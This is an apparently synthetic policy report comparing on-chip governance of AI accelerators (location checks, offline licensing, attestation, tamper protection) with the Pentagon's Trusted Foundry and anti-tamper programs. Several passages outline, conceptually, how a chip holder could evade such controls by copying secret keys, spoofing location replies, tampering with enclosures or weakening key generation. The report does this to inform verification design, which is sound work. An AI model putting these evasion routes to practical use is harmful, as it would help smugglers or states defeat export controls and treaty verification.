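# Lessons from defense trusted supply for verifying hardware-based AI governance

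## On-chip governance of AI computing and the meaning of trusted supply

On-chip governance uses functions built into an AI chip, its firmware or its enclosure to report or restrict where and how people use the chip. The idea comes mostly from people who work on export controls and on possible international agreements about AI. Trusted supply is the older practice of defense ministries buying chips from vetted suppliers, so that the parts in a missile or a radio are authentic and free of malicious changes. It protects a chip's buyer from the makers and sellers, while on-chip governance protects the seller's government, or a treaty partner, from the buyer. The engineering still overlaps considerably, and the defense sector has decades of experience with it.

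### The chips and the companies behind them

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running an AI model requires. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made for video games. A GPU has tens of thousands of computing cores, according to the February 2026 annual report of Nvidia, the leading designer. Accelerators are usually linked together. One configuration of Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled system, and a large data center can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively one computer. The chip holder, or whoever physically possesses the chips, is therefore usually an organization with a building, a large power supply and its own technicians.

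Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Henry Fund (2025), a University of Iowa investment fund, lists the company's heavy reliance on TSMC of Taiwan among the risks of owning the stock. TSMC operates foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. After fabrication, the foundry or a specialist firm packages the chip by mounting the processor and its memory close together on a shared base and enclosing them as one unit. Nvidia then sells modules and whole racks, often through server makers, system integrators and distributors. These firms supply and install the equipment for cloud companies, AI developers and other data center owners, so a chip may change hands several times before it is switched on.

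Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge. Nvidia has spent more than $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding, and over 7.5 million developers use its CUDA software, which ties their programs to its hardware. The barriers in fabrication are equipment and the skill to run it. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed governance mechanisms, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips finer than the 14-nanometer generation as of 2023. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of these chips.

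This concentration is much of the appeal of on-chip governance, since a handful of firms could put a new feature into nearly every advanced AI chip. Other electronics would be little affected, because high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They also note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have begun designing their own chips, so a regulator needs the cooperation of a growing number of designers.

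### Proving location and limiting use

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Enforcement is weakest after the sale. Exporters and the Commerce Department have no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has gone abroad, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

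On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang mentioned Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling, and conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone.

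Location verification is one response. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, the chip replies, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after six milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,800 kilometers out and back, so the chip is no more than 900 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than twice as far. The exchange does not show what the chip is computing or which city it is in. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration in November 2026 for the Senate's annual defense bill, would require some way to track exported chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry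 Group's Doubts* (2026).

A limit on use goes further than a location check because the chip itself enforces the rule. Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a valid license, a short coded file from a regulator or the manufacturer. A data center in Malaysia, for example, might receive licenses that each allow about a month of computing. The chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when the allowance is used up. If an inspector finds the racks empty, the regulator issues no more licenses, and the smuggled chips become nearly worthless within a month or so. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version that manufacturers could send to some existing chips as a firmware update. Errors can do more harm than with location checks, because a license that fails to arrive can halt a data center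 that has followed the rules, while a wrong distance reading leads to an inquiry.

These ideas are only a few years old as policy proposals. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from export restrictions. The following January, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". Kulp and colleagues at RAND published designs the same year for offline licensing and for confining fast connections to a preapproved group of chips. The engineering lags behind the proposals. In April 2026, Ansari rated location checks based on software and signal delay as a near-term prospect, but built-in metering and off-switches as still needing research and development.

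### Keys, signatures, firmware and the root of trust

Both uses require a way to tell a real chip's message from a forgery remotely, and digital signatures provide one. The chip holds a secret key, a very large number that should never leave it, and the manufacturer publishes a matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that message and that chip, but cannot feasibly work out the secret key. In the Singapore example, the server would put a fresh random number in each message for the chip to sign, so that nobody could reuse an old answer. For licensing, the regulator signs the license, and the chip checks it against a public key that the manufacturer has built in.

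Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Many governance rules would be implemented in firmware, so anyone who could replace it could rewrite the rules. Manufacturers guard against this by signing the firmware. When the device powers on, a small piece of permanent code checks the signature and loads the firmware only if it is valid, a procedure called secure boot.

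That permanent code needs a starting point that nothing else on the device can verify. This is the root of trust, a small part of the device, usually holding a secret key, on which the device's other security claims depend. On Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU, it consists of keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. The chip can use them to produce a remote attestation, a signed report that proves its identity and software state to a distant verifier. The verifier is anyone who needs to know whether a claim about the chip is true, such as a regulator or a treaty partner.

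Similar hardware already lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers and keeps unauthorized applications off the iPhone, as CNAS points out. The method depends on the key staying secret, however. Someone who copied the key from a chip in Shenzhen could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer in the chip's place, and the signature, random number and timing would all pass verification.

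### Three grades of tamper protection

Keeping the key inside the chip is thus a physical problem as well as a mathematical one. Anti-tamper measures are meant to prevent or delay the reverse engineering or alteration of a device in someone else's hands. Engineers distinguish three grades.

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it. It can use something as simple as a seal, or a way of mounting components so that nobody can take them apart and put them back without leaving marks. These measures do not prevent tampering, so they work only if someone inspects the device and the holder has something to lose from discovery.

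A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, for example because its components are embedded in a material that is difficult to cut or dissolve. O'Gara and colleagues define a device as tamper-resistant if tampering with it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. Scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are both getting cheaper, so a device becomes less tamper-resistant over time.

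A tamper-responding device destroys its secrets when someone opens it. A fine mesh of conductors around the device might detect drilling or cutting and trigger deletion of the key that the GPU needs to start. Such sensors usually need power even during shipping, and a false alarm ruins a working chip. In a cluster of many thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms would be a regular nuisance.

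Which grade is enough depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and what must be protected. CNAS distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who will spend little and fear exposure, those who will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not care who finds out. It says tamper evidence could suffice where occasional physical inspection is possible. Ansari goes further, arguing that even treaty verification should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic. That argument is sound as long as inspections take place, but it shifts expense from engineering to inspection and leaves no protection if a government expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. For harder settings, CNAS wants designers to work toward chips that nobody can practically tamper with. It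 estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

### Four questions inside "trusted chip"

Policy papers often use the phrase "trusted chip" for all of these aims. Andreas Schumacher objects to this in *Trusted Chips*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Engineers, Schumacher writes, have used the phrase narrowly to mean either a small processor with built-in cryptography, such as the security module in a laptop, or a controlled supply chain like that of the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program, which dates from 2003. Policymakers have since broadened it to cover export control, trade protection and cybersecurity. Schumacher recommends settling each objective separately instead of looking for a common definition. For AI chips, it helps to separate four questions, because a chip can pass on one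 and fail on another.

The simplest question is whether the chip is genuine, meaning that it is the product it appears to be and comes from the maker it appears to come from. Buyers have reason to check this, since there were reports in late 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Every part was real, but the finished product was not what Nvidia had sold. Smuggled chips, however, are normally authentic, because that is what buyers pay for, so confirming that a chip is genuine does very little to show whether it was exported legally.

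A genuine chip may still contain functions that its buyer does not know about. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to the circuits during design or manufacture, and a backdoor is any hidden means of access or control, whoever put it there. Both can be hard to find because the circuits involved can be very small. One proposed licensing circuit, which could check a license and switch off part of a chip's logic, needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. A malicious circuit of the same size would make up about one two-millionth of the H100's transistors. A foreign buyer may also view an on-chip governance mechanism, such as the licensing circuit, much like the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which CNAS cites as a warning. That chip was supposed to secure communications but contained a built-in way for officials to read them.

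Governance also depends on whether the chip can withstand attacks by its own holder. Most commercial chip security protects the user from thieves and hackers, but in governance the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the hardware and years to study it. A secure supply chain does not protect against such an attacker. Schumacher makes a related distinction between trusted supply, which is inbound and gets sound chips to one's own side, and export control, which is outbound and keeps chips from an adversary. He is right that a certificate for trusted supply does not help with export control, but the tools for protecting keys and detecting changes serve both.

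Finally, even if a manufacturer knows that its mechanism works and does nothing else, a rival government has no reason to believe this. Attestation doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier must still trust whoever made the chip and installed its key. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements on AI, but verifying others would require major investment. One scheme it describes would use special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked.

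The level of certainty a verifier needs also varies. CSIS suggests that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance, while critical defense systems would require more. For AI chips, even 95% could be too low. If exporters had shipped two million chips, the noncompliant 5% would be 100,000 chips. A buyer who could gather them all would have about the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training a leading model in early 2025.

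Defense establishments have faced all four questions in practice, against real opponents, and their record includes costs and failures. The Trusted Foundry program, the Pentagon's later dealings with foreign foundries and several alleged backdoors, some confirmed and some not, bear on whether chips are genuine and unaltered. The Pentagon's anti-tamper program is meant to protect exported weapons from the people who hold them. Precedents for confirmation at a distance include the attestation of government computers, item-by-item accounting for cryptographic equipment and the inspection of weapons after export. Foreign customers have long worried that the seller of a weapon kept a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the holder disable the equipment.

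## The Trusted Foundry program and the reversal of its threat model

The Trusted Foundry program was the Pentagon's main attempt to ensure that its most sensitive chips were genuine and unaltered. It replaced the government's own chip plant. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened the plant in 1990 and had National Semiconductor run it, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980–2025* (2025). The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged the plant obsolete or otherwise inadequate, and too expensive to keep near the state of the art.

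### From a government plant to a contract with IBM

A new government plant would have had the same problem. In 2002 the Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises it, about building one, and the institute found the idea far from economical. The institute's Brian Cohen explained the calculation to Congress in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market* (2007). By a common rule of thumb, a chip factory needs annual revenue of three times its construction cost. A $5 billion plant would therefore need $15 billion a year, but the Pentagon and its contractors were buying perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion worth of chips, most of them ordinary catalog parts.

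The alternative was to pay a commercial factory to add security. On October 10, 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz set out a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy. Its five goals were to identify facilities, identify products, find near-term solutions, start research and keep the commercial chip industry healthy. IBM was the near-term solution. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the GAO, described it as the only US-based company able to meet the need for trusted leading-edge chips. The NSA set up an office in January 2004 to manage the IBM contract. Pentagon guidance that month required programs with the highest assurance needs to have their custom chips made through a trusted foundry.

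Under the "take or pay" contract, the government paid in advance each year for a set amount of manufacturing and lost whatever it had not ordered by the end of the year. The contract could run for ten years, renewed annually. In return, IBM upgraded its facilities and security procedures. The staff who protected the product held clearances up to the Secret level, and accountability controls were supposed to guarantee that the factory had made the parts as ordered. IBM also promised two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process so that weapons programs could place a last order, since a weapon may stay in service for decades after the commercial market has dropped its chips.

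The NSA's office lowered prices by pooling orders. A factory prints circuits through masks, which are patterned plates specific to each design, and a set for the 90-nanometer generation cost more than $1 million. The office put an average of 15 designs on each shared production run, which would cut the mask cost to about $70,000 per design. It organized 13 such runs in fiscal 2006 and estimated its total savings at more than $160 million compared with market prices.

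The program was cheap by Pentagon standards. The department's share was about $31.2 million in fiscal 2005 and was due to rise to $40 million. The NSA matched it, bringing the total for access to between $62 million and $80 million a year. Individual weapons programs also paid for their own chips. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2009 lists between $41 million and $43 million a year, close to what Cohen had told Congress to expect for the department's half.

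### Accredited suppliers and the share of chips they covered

In 2006 the program expanded to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency that also arranges production of obsolete parts, accredits suppliers whose premises and staff pass security checks. Its list includes design houses, mask makers, packagers, testers and brokers as well as foundries. The list grew from 64 suppliers in August 2014, according to GAO, to 82 in early 2024, according to CSIS. In 2014 IBM and 15 other suppliers could fabricate chips, but industry officials told GAO that customers made minimal use of the other 15, mainly because they lacked IBM's technology.

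Most military chips never passed through this system. The Pentagon had no exact count, partly because its contractors' subsystem engineers choose most of the parts. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that total defense demand for chips in fiscal 2004 might be $3.6 billion or more. From the $3.6 billion figure, it estimated demand for custom chips at $300 million to $400 million, or about a tenth. The Defense Science Board called that estimate very crude and probably too high. Business through the IBM contract came to a little more than $100 million in fiscal 2006, or 2 to 3 percent of Cohen's estimate for all defense chip purchases.

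Victoria Coleman (2023) reported for a panel of 27 experts, in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, that the vast majority of defense chip purchases still did not use the trusted supply chain. The panel also found that some custom chips for military use did not come from an accredited supplier, although a Pentagon official had testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015) that they must.

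### IBM's exit and the loss of the leading edge

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. The deal closed in July 2015. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, which Coleman cites as a sign of how difficult the industry's economics had become.

GAO convincingly attributes the Pentagon's position to a strategy that addressed integrity (keeping malicious content out of chips) and confidentiality (keeping secrets from getting out of them) but not the risk of depending on one supplier. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action on supply ten years before. GAO looked at the other accredited suppliers and at other American and foreign foundries, and found no near-term alternative to the former IBM lines. Andre Gudger, a Pentagon industrial policy official, told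 the same hearing that losing those lines entirely would cost the department more than $1 billion. Access fees of $80 million a year would have totaled $800 million over ten years.

GlobalFoundries won accreditation and kept the lines running, so the Pentagon kept its supply of trusted chips, but the technology fell behind. In 2015 GAO still counted anything of 90 nanometers or smaller as leading-edge, while a Navy engineer at the hearing put the state of the art at 10 nanometers. The Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the Pentagon was at very high risk of soon losing its only source of advanced trusted parts and had no plan for losing it. The accreditors approved GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023 and had no plan to accredit anything finer. By then TSMC was making Nvidia's H100 on a much more advanced process, so no accredited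 foundry could have produced a leading AI chip.

Pentagon officials have since moved away from relying on trusted factories. The Department of Defense's *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019) called the model outdated, and in 2020 the department turned to "quantifiable assurance", a method still in development that would measure and reduce the risks of buying from commercial factories. The old suppliers have nevertheless continued to receive contracts. IBM, which no longer owned the factories, received $275 million to set up secure production inside commercial plants, according to Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $275M DOD semiconductor security contract* (2019). Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) reports a further ten-year award of $576 million. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a ten-year contract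 with a ceiling of $3.1 billion, though the first payment was only $17.3 million. Intel has received a $3 billion award under a separate program, Secure Enclave, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*.

The episode is a warning about relying on a few chipmakers for AI governance. Dealing with only a few is convenient for a regulator, but the Pentagon had the same convenience with IBM until one corporate decision ended it. The Pentagon also had little leverage because it had to rely on its spending, which made up less than 1 percent of the chip market by 2015. A regulator can use the law instead, but only over companies in its jurisdiction.

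### The attacker before delivery and the attacker after it

In defense supply, the attacker is typically a foreign intelligence service, and it has to reach the chip before the military does. It might recruit someone at the designer, the mask maker, the factory or the packaging plant, or intercept a shipment. It wants to steal the secrets in the design or make a hidden change that it can exploit later. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier imagined a Navy ship's screens going dark during a blockade because the Chinese army had planted a switch in a radar chip five years earlier. The Navy, as the chip holder, is the victim of this attack and has every reason to help find the change.

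The number of chips affected depends on when the attacker gets access. A change to the design or the masks goes into every unit, while a later change can target a particular customer. The Defense Science Board's example of a targeted attack comes from the early 1980s, when Soviet agents intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy every document typed.

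The holder's great advantage is that it can take chips apart. If 5 percent of the chips in a shipment contain a malicious change, a random sample of 60 will include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If the change is in the masks, a single chip is enough. But if a targeted change affects only one chip in 10,000, a sample of 60 will miss it more than 99 times in 100.

Even with the right chip on the bench, a laboratory often can't recognize a malicious change. The Navy engineer, Brett Hamilton, asked the committee to consider finding 1,000 malicious transistors among 20 billion. Laboratories have methods for hunting hardware trojans, but Hamilton thought "we can't really test our way out of this problem". The Defense Science Board had made a stronger claim: "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". Because of that belief, the program paid to secure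 the factory instead of inspecting its output.

In on-chip governance, the potential attacker is the chip's holder rather than its supplier. The holder might want to run a forbidden workload, falsify the chip's location or use the chip after its license expires. It does not need an accomplice in the factory, because it owns the building, controls the power, cooling and network, and can take as long as it likes. The defender is the verifier, who may be thousands of kilometers away and usually sees only what the chip reports.

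The ability to destroy samples also passes to the attacker, which may be the most damaging part of the change. A spy who plants a hardware trojan gets one attempt, often without seeing the finished system, and may wait years to learn whether it works. A chip holder can ruin fifty accelerators in a laboratory while learning how to extract a key or disable a sensor, then apply the method to the next ten thousand. The holder also learns immediately whether each attempt worked. The designer must choose the defenses before the chip is made and cannot replace the circuits afterward.

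### Where the reversal is less neat

The Defense Science Board worried about unauthorized process changes and outright substitutions at foundries, and the Trusted Foundry program was meant to protect that stage. But Coleman's panel concluded that, for state-of-the-art chips, making the masks and wafers is the least vulnerable part of a chip's life, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to make a change there without detection. The panel placed the highest risks in design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration, and complained that past efforts had concentrated on the factory. It judged that the Trusted Foundry model mainly protects classified information and does not by itself provide further assurance.

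If the panel is right, the Pentagon spent most of its effort on the wrong stage. Anyone worried about a hidden function in an AI chip should likewise closely examine the design files, the firmware and the loading of keys, not only the wafers' manufacture in Taiwan.

Defense planners have sometimes treated the holder of hardware as an adversary. The Defense Department's wider strategy, which includes trusted suppliers, also covers equipment that an enemy captures in battle. The Defense Science Board treated capture as a separate problem and recommended anti-tamper protection for chips that had already proved trustworthy, along with a national program to develop that protection. AI governance therefore reverses the threat model of the Trusted Foundry program, but not that of all defense work.

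### Who distrusts whom

AI governance covers several distinct situations. Each cell in the table shows who has reason to distrust the party at the top of the column, and why. The first row shows defense supply for comparison. The AI rows assume that an American company designs the chips and a foundry in Taiwan makes them.

| Setting | Designer | Factory | Holder | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
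| Defense supply | Holder: altered or leaked designs | Holder: altered chips, leaked secrets | Nobody, until an enemy captures the equipment | Nobody: the holder does its own checking |
| Domestic regulation | Verifier, mildly: weak features that suit customers | Verifier, mildly: errors or foreign interference | Verifier: evasion of limits | Holder, mildly: leaked trade secrets, overreach |
| Export control | Holder: hidden access for Washington. Verifier, mildly: an interest in sales | Verifier, mildly: leaked keys. Holder: added circuits | Verifier: smuggling, tampering | Holder: spying, remote shutdown |
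| Treaty between rivals | Rival state: backdoors, secret exemptions for the designer's own side | Both states: the other's influence over the plant | The other state: tampering, undeclared use | Holder: spying, sabotage |

Domestic regulation is the mildest case. An American cloud company might cheat on a reporting rule, but it has offices, employees and bank accounts within reach of a court, and it can sue if the regulator misuses its data. A tamper-evident seal and an occasional inspection could well be enough.

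Export control is harder because the holder may be a shell company that expects to disappear, but the verifier can get some help from the supply chain. The US government can give orders to the designer, and the designer can inspect what the foundry delivers, so both can work against the holder. This cooperation also gives the foreign buyer reason to wonder what else the government and the designer have agreed on.

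In a treaty between rivals, both problems occur at once. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and both use chips from the same American designer. American inspectors would fear that technicians had altered the chips in China to under-report how much computing they do. Chinese officials would fear that the same chips were leaking China's AI models, or that the United States could switch them off in a crisis. Both sides' fears are reasonable, and evidence that resolves one side's would not resolve the other's.

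For chips in the United States, China would be the verifier, and the holder, the designer and possibly the factory would all have ties to its rival. American technicians would not need to tamper with the chips if the designer had left a secret exemption for them. China would therefore have to establish both that the reporting function was designed to report accurately and that nobody had altered it since. The Trusted Foundry program offers no help with this case because the holder of its chips always wanted the truth about them.

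*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses the problem of untrusted suppliers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think functions built into AI chips could offer the greatest transparency into what the chips are doing. But they also find severe security challenges and warn that states may need to replace insecure chips. One alternative they describe is a separate device, vetted by both sides, that intercepts data passing between chips. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the chip holder's fear that one government could shut down its data centers. They judge that most of these methods will remain possible to circumvent until substantial further research is done.

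Protection against one side's cheating often gets in the way of the other side's checks. An enclosure that erases its keys when opened protects well against a dishonest holder, but it also stops an honest holder from looking inside for a backdoor. If the treaty lets the holder open chips freely, the verifier can no longer tell inspection from tampering.

The two sides could avoid part of this problem if, before anyone loads keys or seals the enclosures, the holder picks chips at random from the shipment and takes them apart in front of the other side's experts. The supplier cannot know which chips the holder will choose, so it cannot keep the bad ones out of the sample. The two sides then seal the rest together. This gives the party that fears a backdoor the defense buyer's right to destroy samples, while keeping the seals for the party that fears tampering.

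The weak point is the laboratory work, because inspectors must compare a scanned chip with a published design and notice a very small difference. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem. The procedure would also not cover chips already in data centers when the treaty began.

### Which defense tools still work

Vetting people and premises remains useful for one narrow job, which is putting a secret key into each chip and recording the matching public key. A dishonest employee could copy the secret keys at that stage. Clearances, access controls and accountability records of the kind IBM adopted would help, but they offer no protection once the chip has left the plant.

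In a treaty, American background checks on a supplier's staff may even count against the supplier. They would do little to reassure a Chinese inspector, since accreditation reassures only those who trust the accreditor. Cohen also pointed out that large foreign chipmakers could not readily clear their plants and staff under the American system.

Destructive testing still works for a holder who fears a backdoor, within the limits Hamilton described, but it is much less useful to a verifier who fears tampering. Opening sixty chips at the port can show that the designer built the governance feature correctly, but it cannot detect tampering by the holder, who has not yet had a chance to interfere. The verifier could later test a random sample from the data center, and the same arithmetic would apply, but only if the holder admits the inspectors and cannot swap the chips first. The holder controls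 both conditions unless an agreement or inspection regime removes that control.

Anonymous purchasing loses the most value when the threat model is reversed. Cohen recommended that the Pentagon hide who was buying ordinary chips, because an attacker who doesn't know where a chip is going cannot easily target it. This is cheap and fairly effective. Export enforcement, however, needs a record of exactly who holds each chip, and smugglers already buy anonymously by ordering through shell companies in places like Malaysia.

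Cohen thought that memory chips used by millions of civilians were hard to subvert because so many people could notice the tampering. A foreign buyer of AI chips gets some of the same protection by buying the model that every American cloud company uses, unless the designer makes a special version for export.

Keeping designs secret is also less useful for AI governance than for defense. The Trusted Foundry program treated design secrecy as one of the main things to protect, which makes sense for a classified radar chip. But the designers of a governance feature have to convince other people to trust it, so they have good reason to publish as much as they can, and only the keys need to stay secret. Baker and colleagues therefore call for open-source designs for the security features in AI chips.

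### Why exported weapons and cryptographic equipment are closer

Exported weapons are a better precedent because the supplier does not fully trust whoever holds the device. When the United States sells a missile or a fighter aircraft, the foreign buyer has physical possession, skilled technicians and possibly an interest in how the weapon works. The seller tries to protect the technology inside and to check later that the buyer still has the weapon. The buyer may suspect that the seller has kept some means of disabling it. With an AI chip in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur, the seller would likewise fear tampering and the buyer would fear a backdoor.

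Cryptographic equipment resembles AI chips in a different way. A secure radio is of limited use without its key, and the US government keeps track of individual devices after issuing them. An AI chip that needed a regularly renewed license would depend on its issuer similarly. The resemblance is weaker in the holders' motives. Most people who hold American cryptographic equipment want to keep it secure, so the tracking mostly has to deal with loss and carelessness, and occasionally with betrayal.

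Both precedents also involve a continuing relationship. An ally that opens a missile without permission risks losing spare parts, ammunition and the next sale, and a unit that loses a radio must answer to its superiors. But a smuggler who has already received the chips wants nothing more from the seller. A rival state may want more chips, but it has its own laboratories and may decide that what it learns from opening one is worth losing future supplies.

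## Whether chips made in foreign foundries can carry governance features

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, so an American regulator relying on a governance feature in one of these chips depends on a factory outside American jurisdiction. A Chinese buyer depends on the same factory, on an island that China claims and the United States supplies with weapons. A treaty body would have no factory of its own. All three need to know whether the feature is present as designed, whether the chip does anything else, and whether its secret key is actually secret.

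### How much production has moved to the United States

TSMC's first Arizona factory has been making chips in volume on a 4-nanometer process since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Handel Jones, head of the market research firm International Business Strategies, estimates its output at about 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC's plants in Taiwan produce 250,000 to 300,000 a month on advanced processes. Jones estimates that Arizona accounts for 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's global supply. That figure covers all customers, including phone makers, so the share for AI chips could be higher or lower. Jones's estimates come from New York Times reporting summarized in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026).

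TSMC's Arizona factories are also about two generations behind its Taiwanese ones. The company plans to start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027, when its Taiwanese factories should already be making 1.6-nanometer chips. Taiwanese rules require its overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind, so the newest AI chips will probably keep coming from Taiwan.

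Packaging has moved even less. Saleem (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the first Arizona-made GB300 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, came off the line in July 2026 but still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona's chips were still being sent there in December. TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). TSMC began early construction of an Arizona packaging plant in 2026, but has not said which chips the plant will handle or when.

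Domestic production would give an American regulator useful legal authority over the plant, but it would not remove the risk of a dishonest employee. An expert interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* thinks it unrealistic to expect foreign governments not to target American foundries. A Chinese buyer also has more reason to worry about a factory in Arizona than about one in Taiwan.

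### From the design file to the finished package

Chip designers rely heavily on software to turn a specification into a layout of circuits. Dean Collins of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pointed out in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) that commercial design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification, but generally don't check that it does nothing else. The tools are proprietary and contain many millions of lines of code, some of it possibly written abroad. Designers also license blocks of circuitry from other companies, and these often include functions the new chip doesn't use. Running a design through rival vendors' tools can reveal discrepancies.

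The designer's engineers have the best chance of noticing an unwanted function. Outsiders have almost no chance unless the designer shows them the files, and even then they may disagree with the designer about what a function is for, as in the dispute over the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military users. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest designer could also misstate the chip's performance. If a chip were twice as fast as advertised, an inspector who estimated computing from hours of use would miss half of it. The inspector could catch a large discrepancy by testing the chip against known models.

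The designer then sends the foundry a layout file, which technicians use to make the masks. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), someone who intercepts the file, or a single employee with access to it, could alter the layout at this point. The designer can compare the original file with a finished chip, but the two never match exactly because foundries routinely add or remove bits of metal to improve their yields. The examiner has to tell those harmless edits from a malicious one.

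A dishonest plant could treat some wafers differently during fabrication. Routine factory tests would probably not reveal this, because they check for faults and a dormant function causes none. Coleman's panel considered masks and wafers the least vulnerable stage for advanced chips. Ansari, however, ranks compromise of the supply chain, whether in design, packaging or the foundry, as the more serious threat from states, because one successful attack can affect a whole production run. The two views are compatible, because such an attack is hard to carry out but would reach a large part of the world's supply if it succeeded, since one company makes most leading AI chips.

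During packaging, an attacker can replace or add a component, possibly only in the units going to a particular customer. A substituted or added component is easier to spot than an altered circuit. Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes an automated infrared machine that can photograph a whole chip in minutes without damaging it. The machine's resolution is about a micron, which is far too coarse to show a modern transistor but could be enough to reveal a missing or misplaced block of circuitry.

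These checks assume that people at one stage would report misconduct at another. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, therefore grades the severity of hardware trojan threats according to which parties collude. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a government coordinates the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user against the verifier.

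### Loading the keys

A verifier should worry most about an attack on the process that gives each chip its secret key and certificate before sale, which requires no change to the circuits. The manufacturer can generate the key on a secure computer and write it into the chip, so a copy also exists outside the chip, at least briefly. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own key from an internal source of randomness and release only the matching public key. Either way, the manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

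The most direct attack is to copy the keys as they are loaded onto the chips. If the chips generate their own keys, an attacker could weaken the source of randomness so that the keys can be guessed. An attacker who controlled the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could certify keys for chips that do not exist, without needing any chip's secret.

A copied key defeats attestation. A laboratory could take the chip apart and compare every transistor with the design without detecting the problem, because copying the key doesn't change the circuit. Anyone with the copy could also forge a signed report showing that an honest holder had broken the rules.

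There is little chance of catching the theft when it happens except through the people and records around the key-loading equipment. For example, an audit might find more certificates than chips, if the factory hasn't falsified its records. The verifier might later notice the same key being used in two places at once, but a careful cheat would prevent this by keeping the real chip offline.

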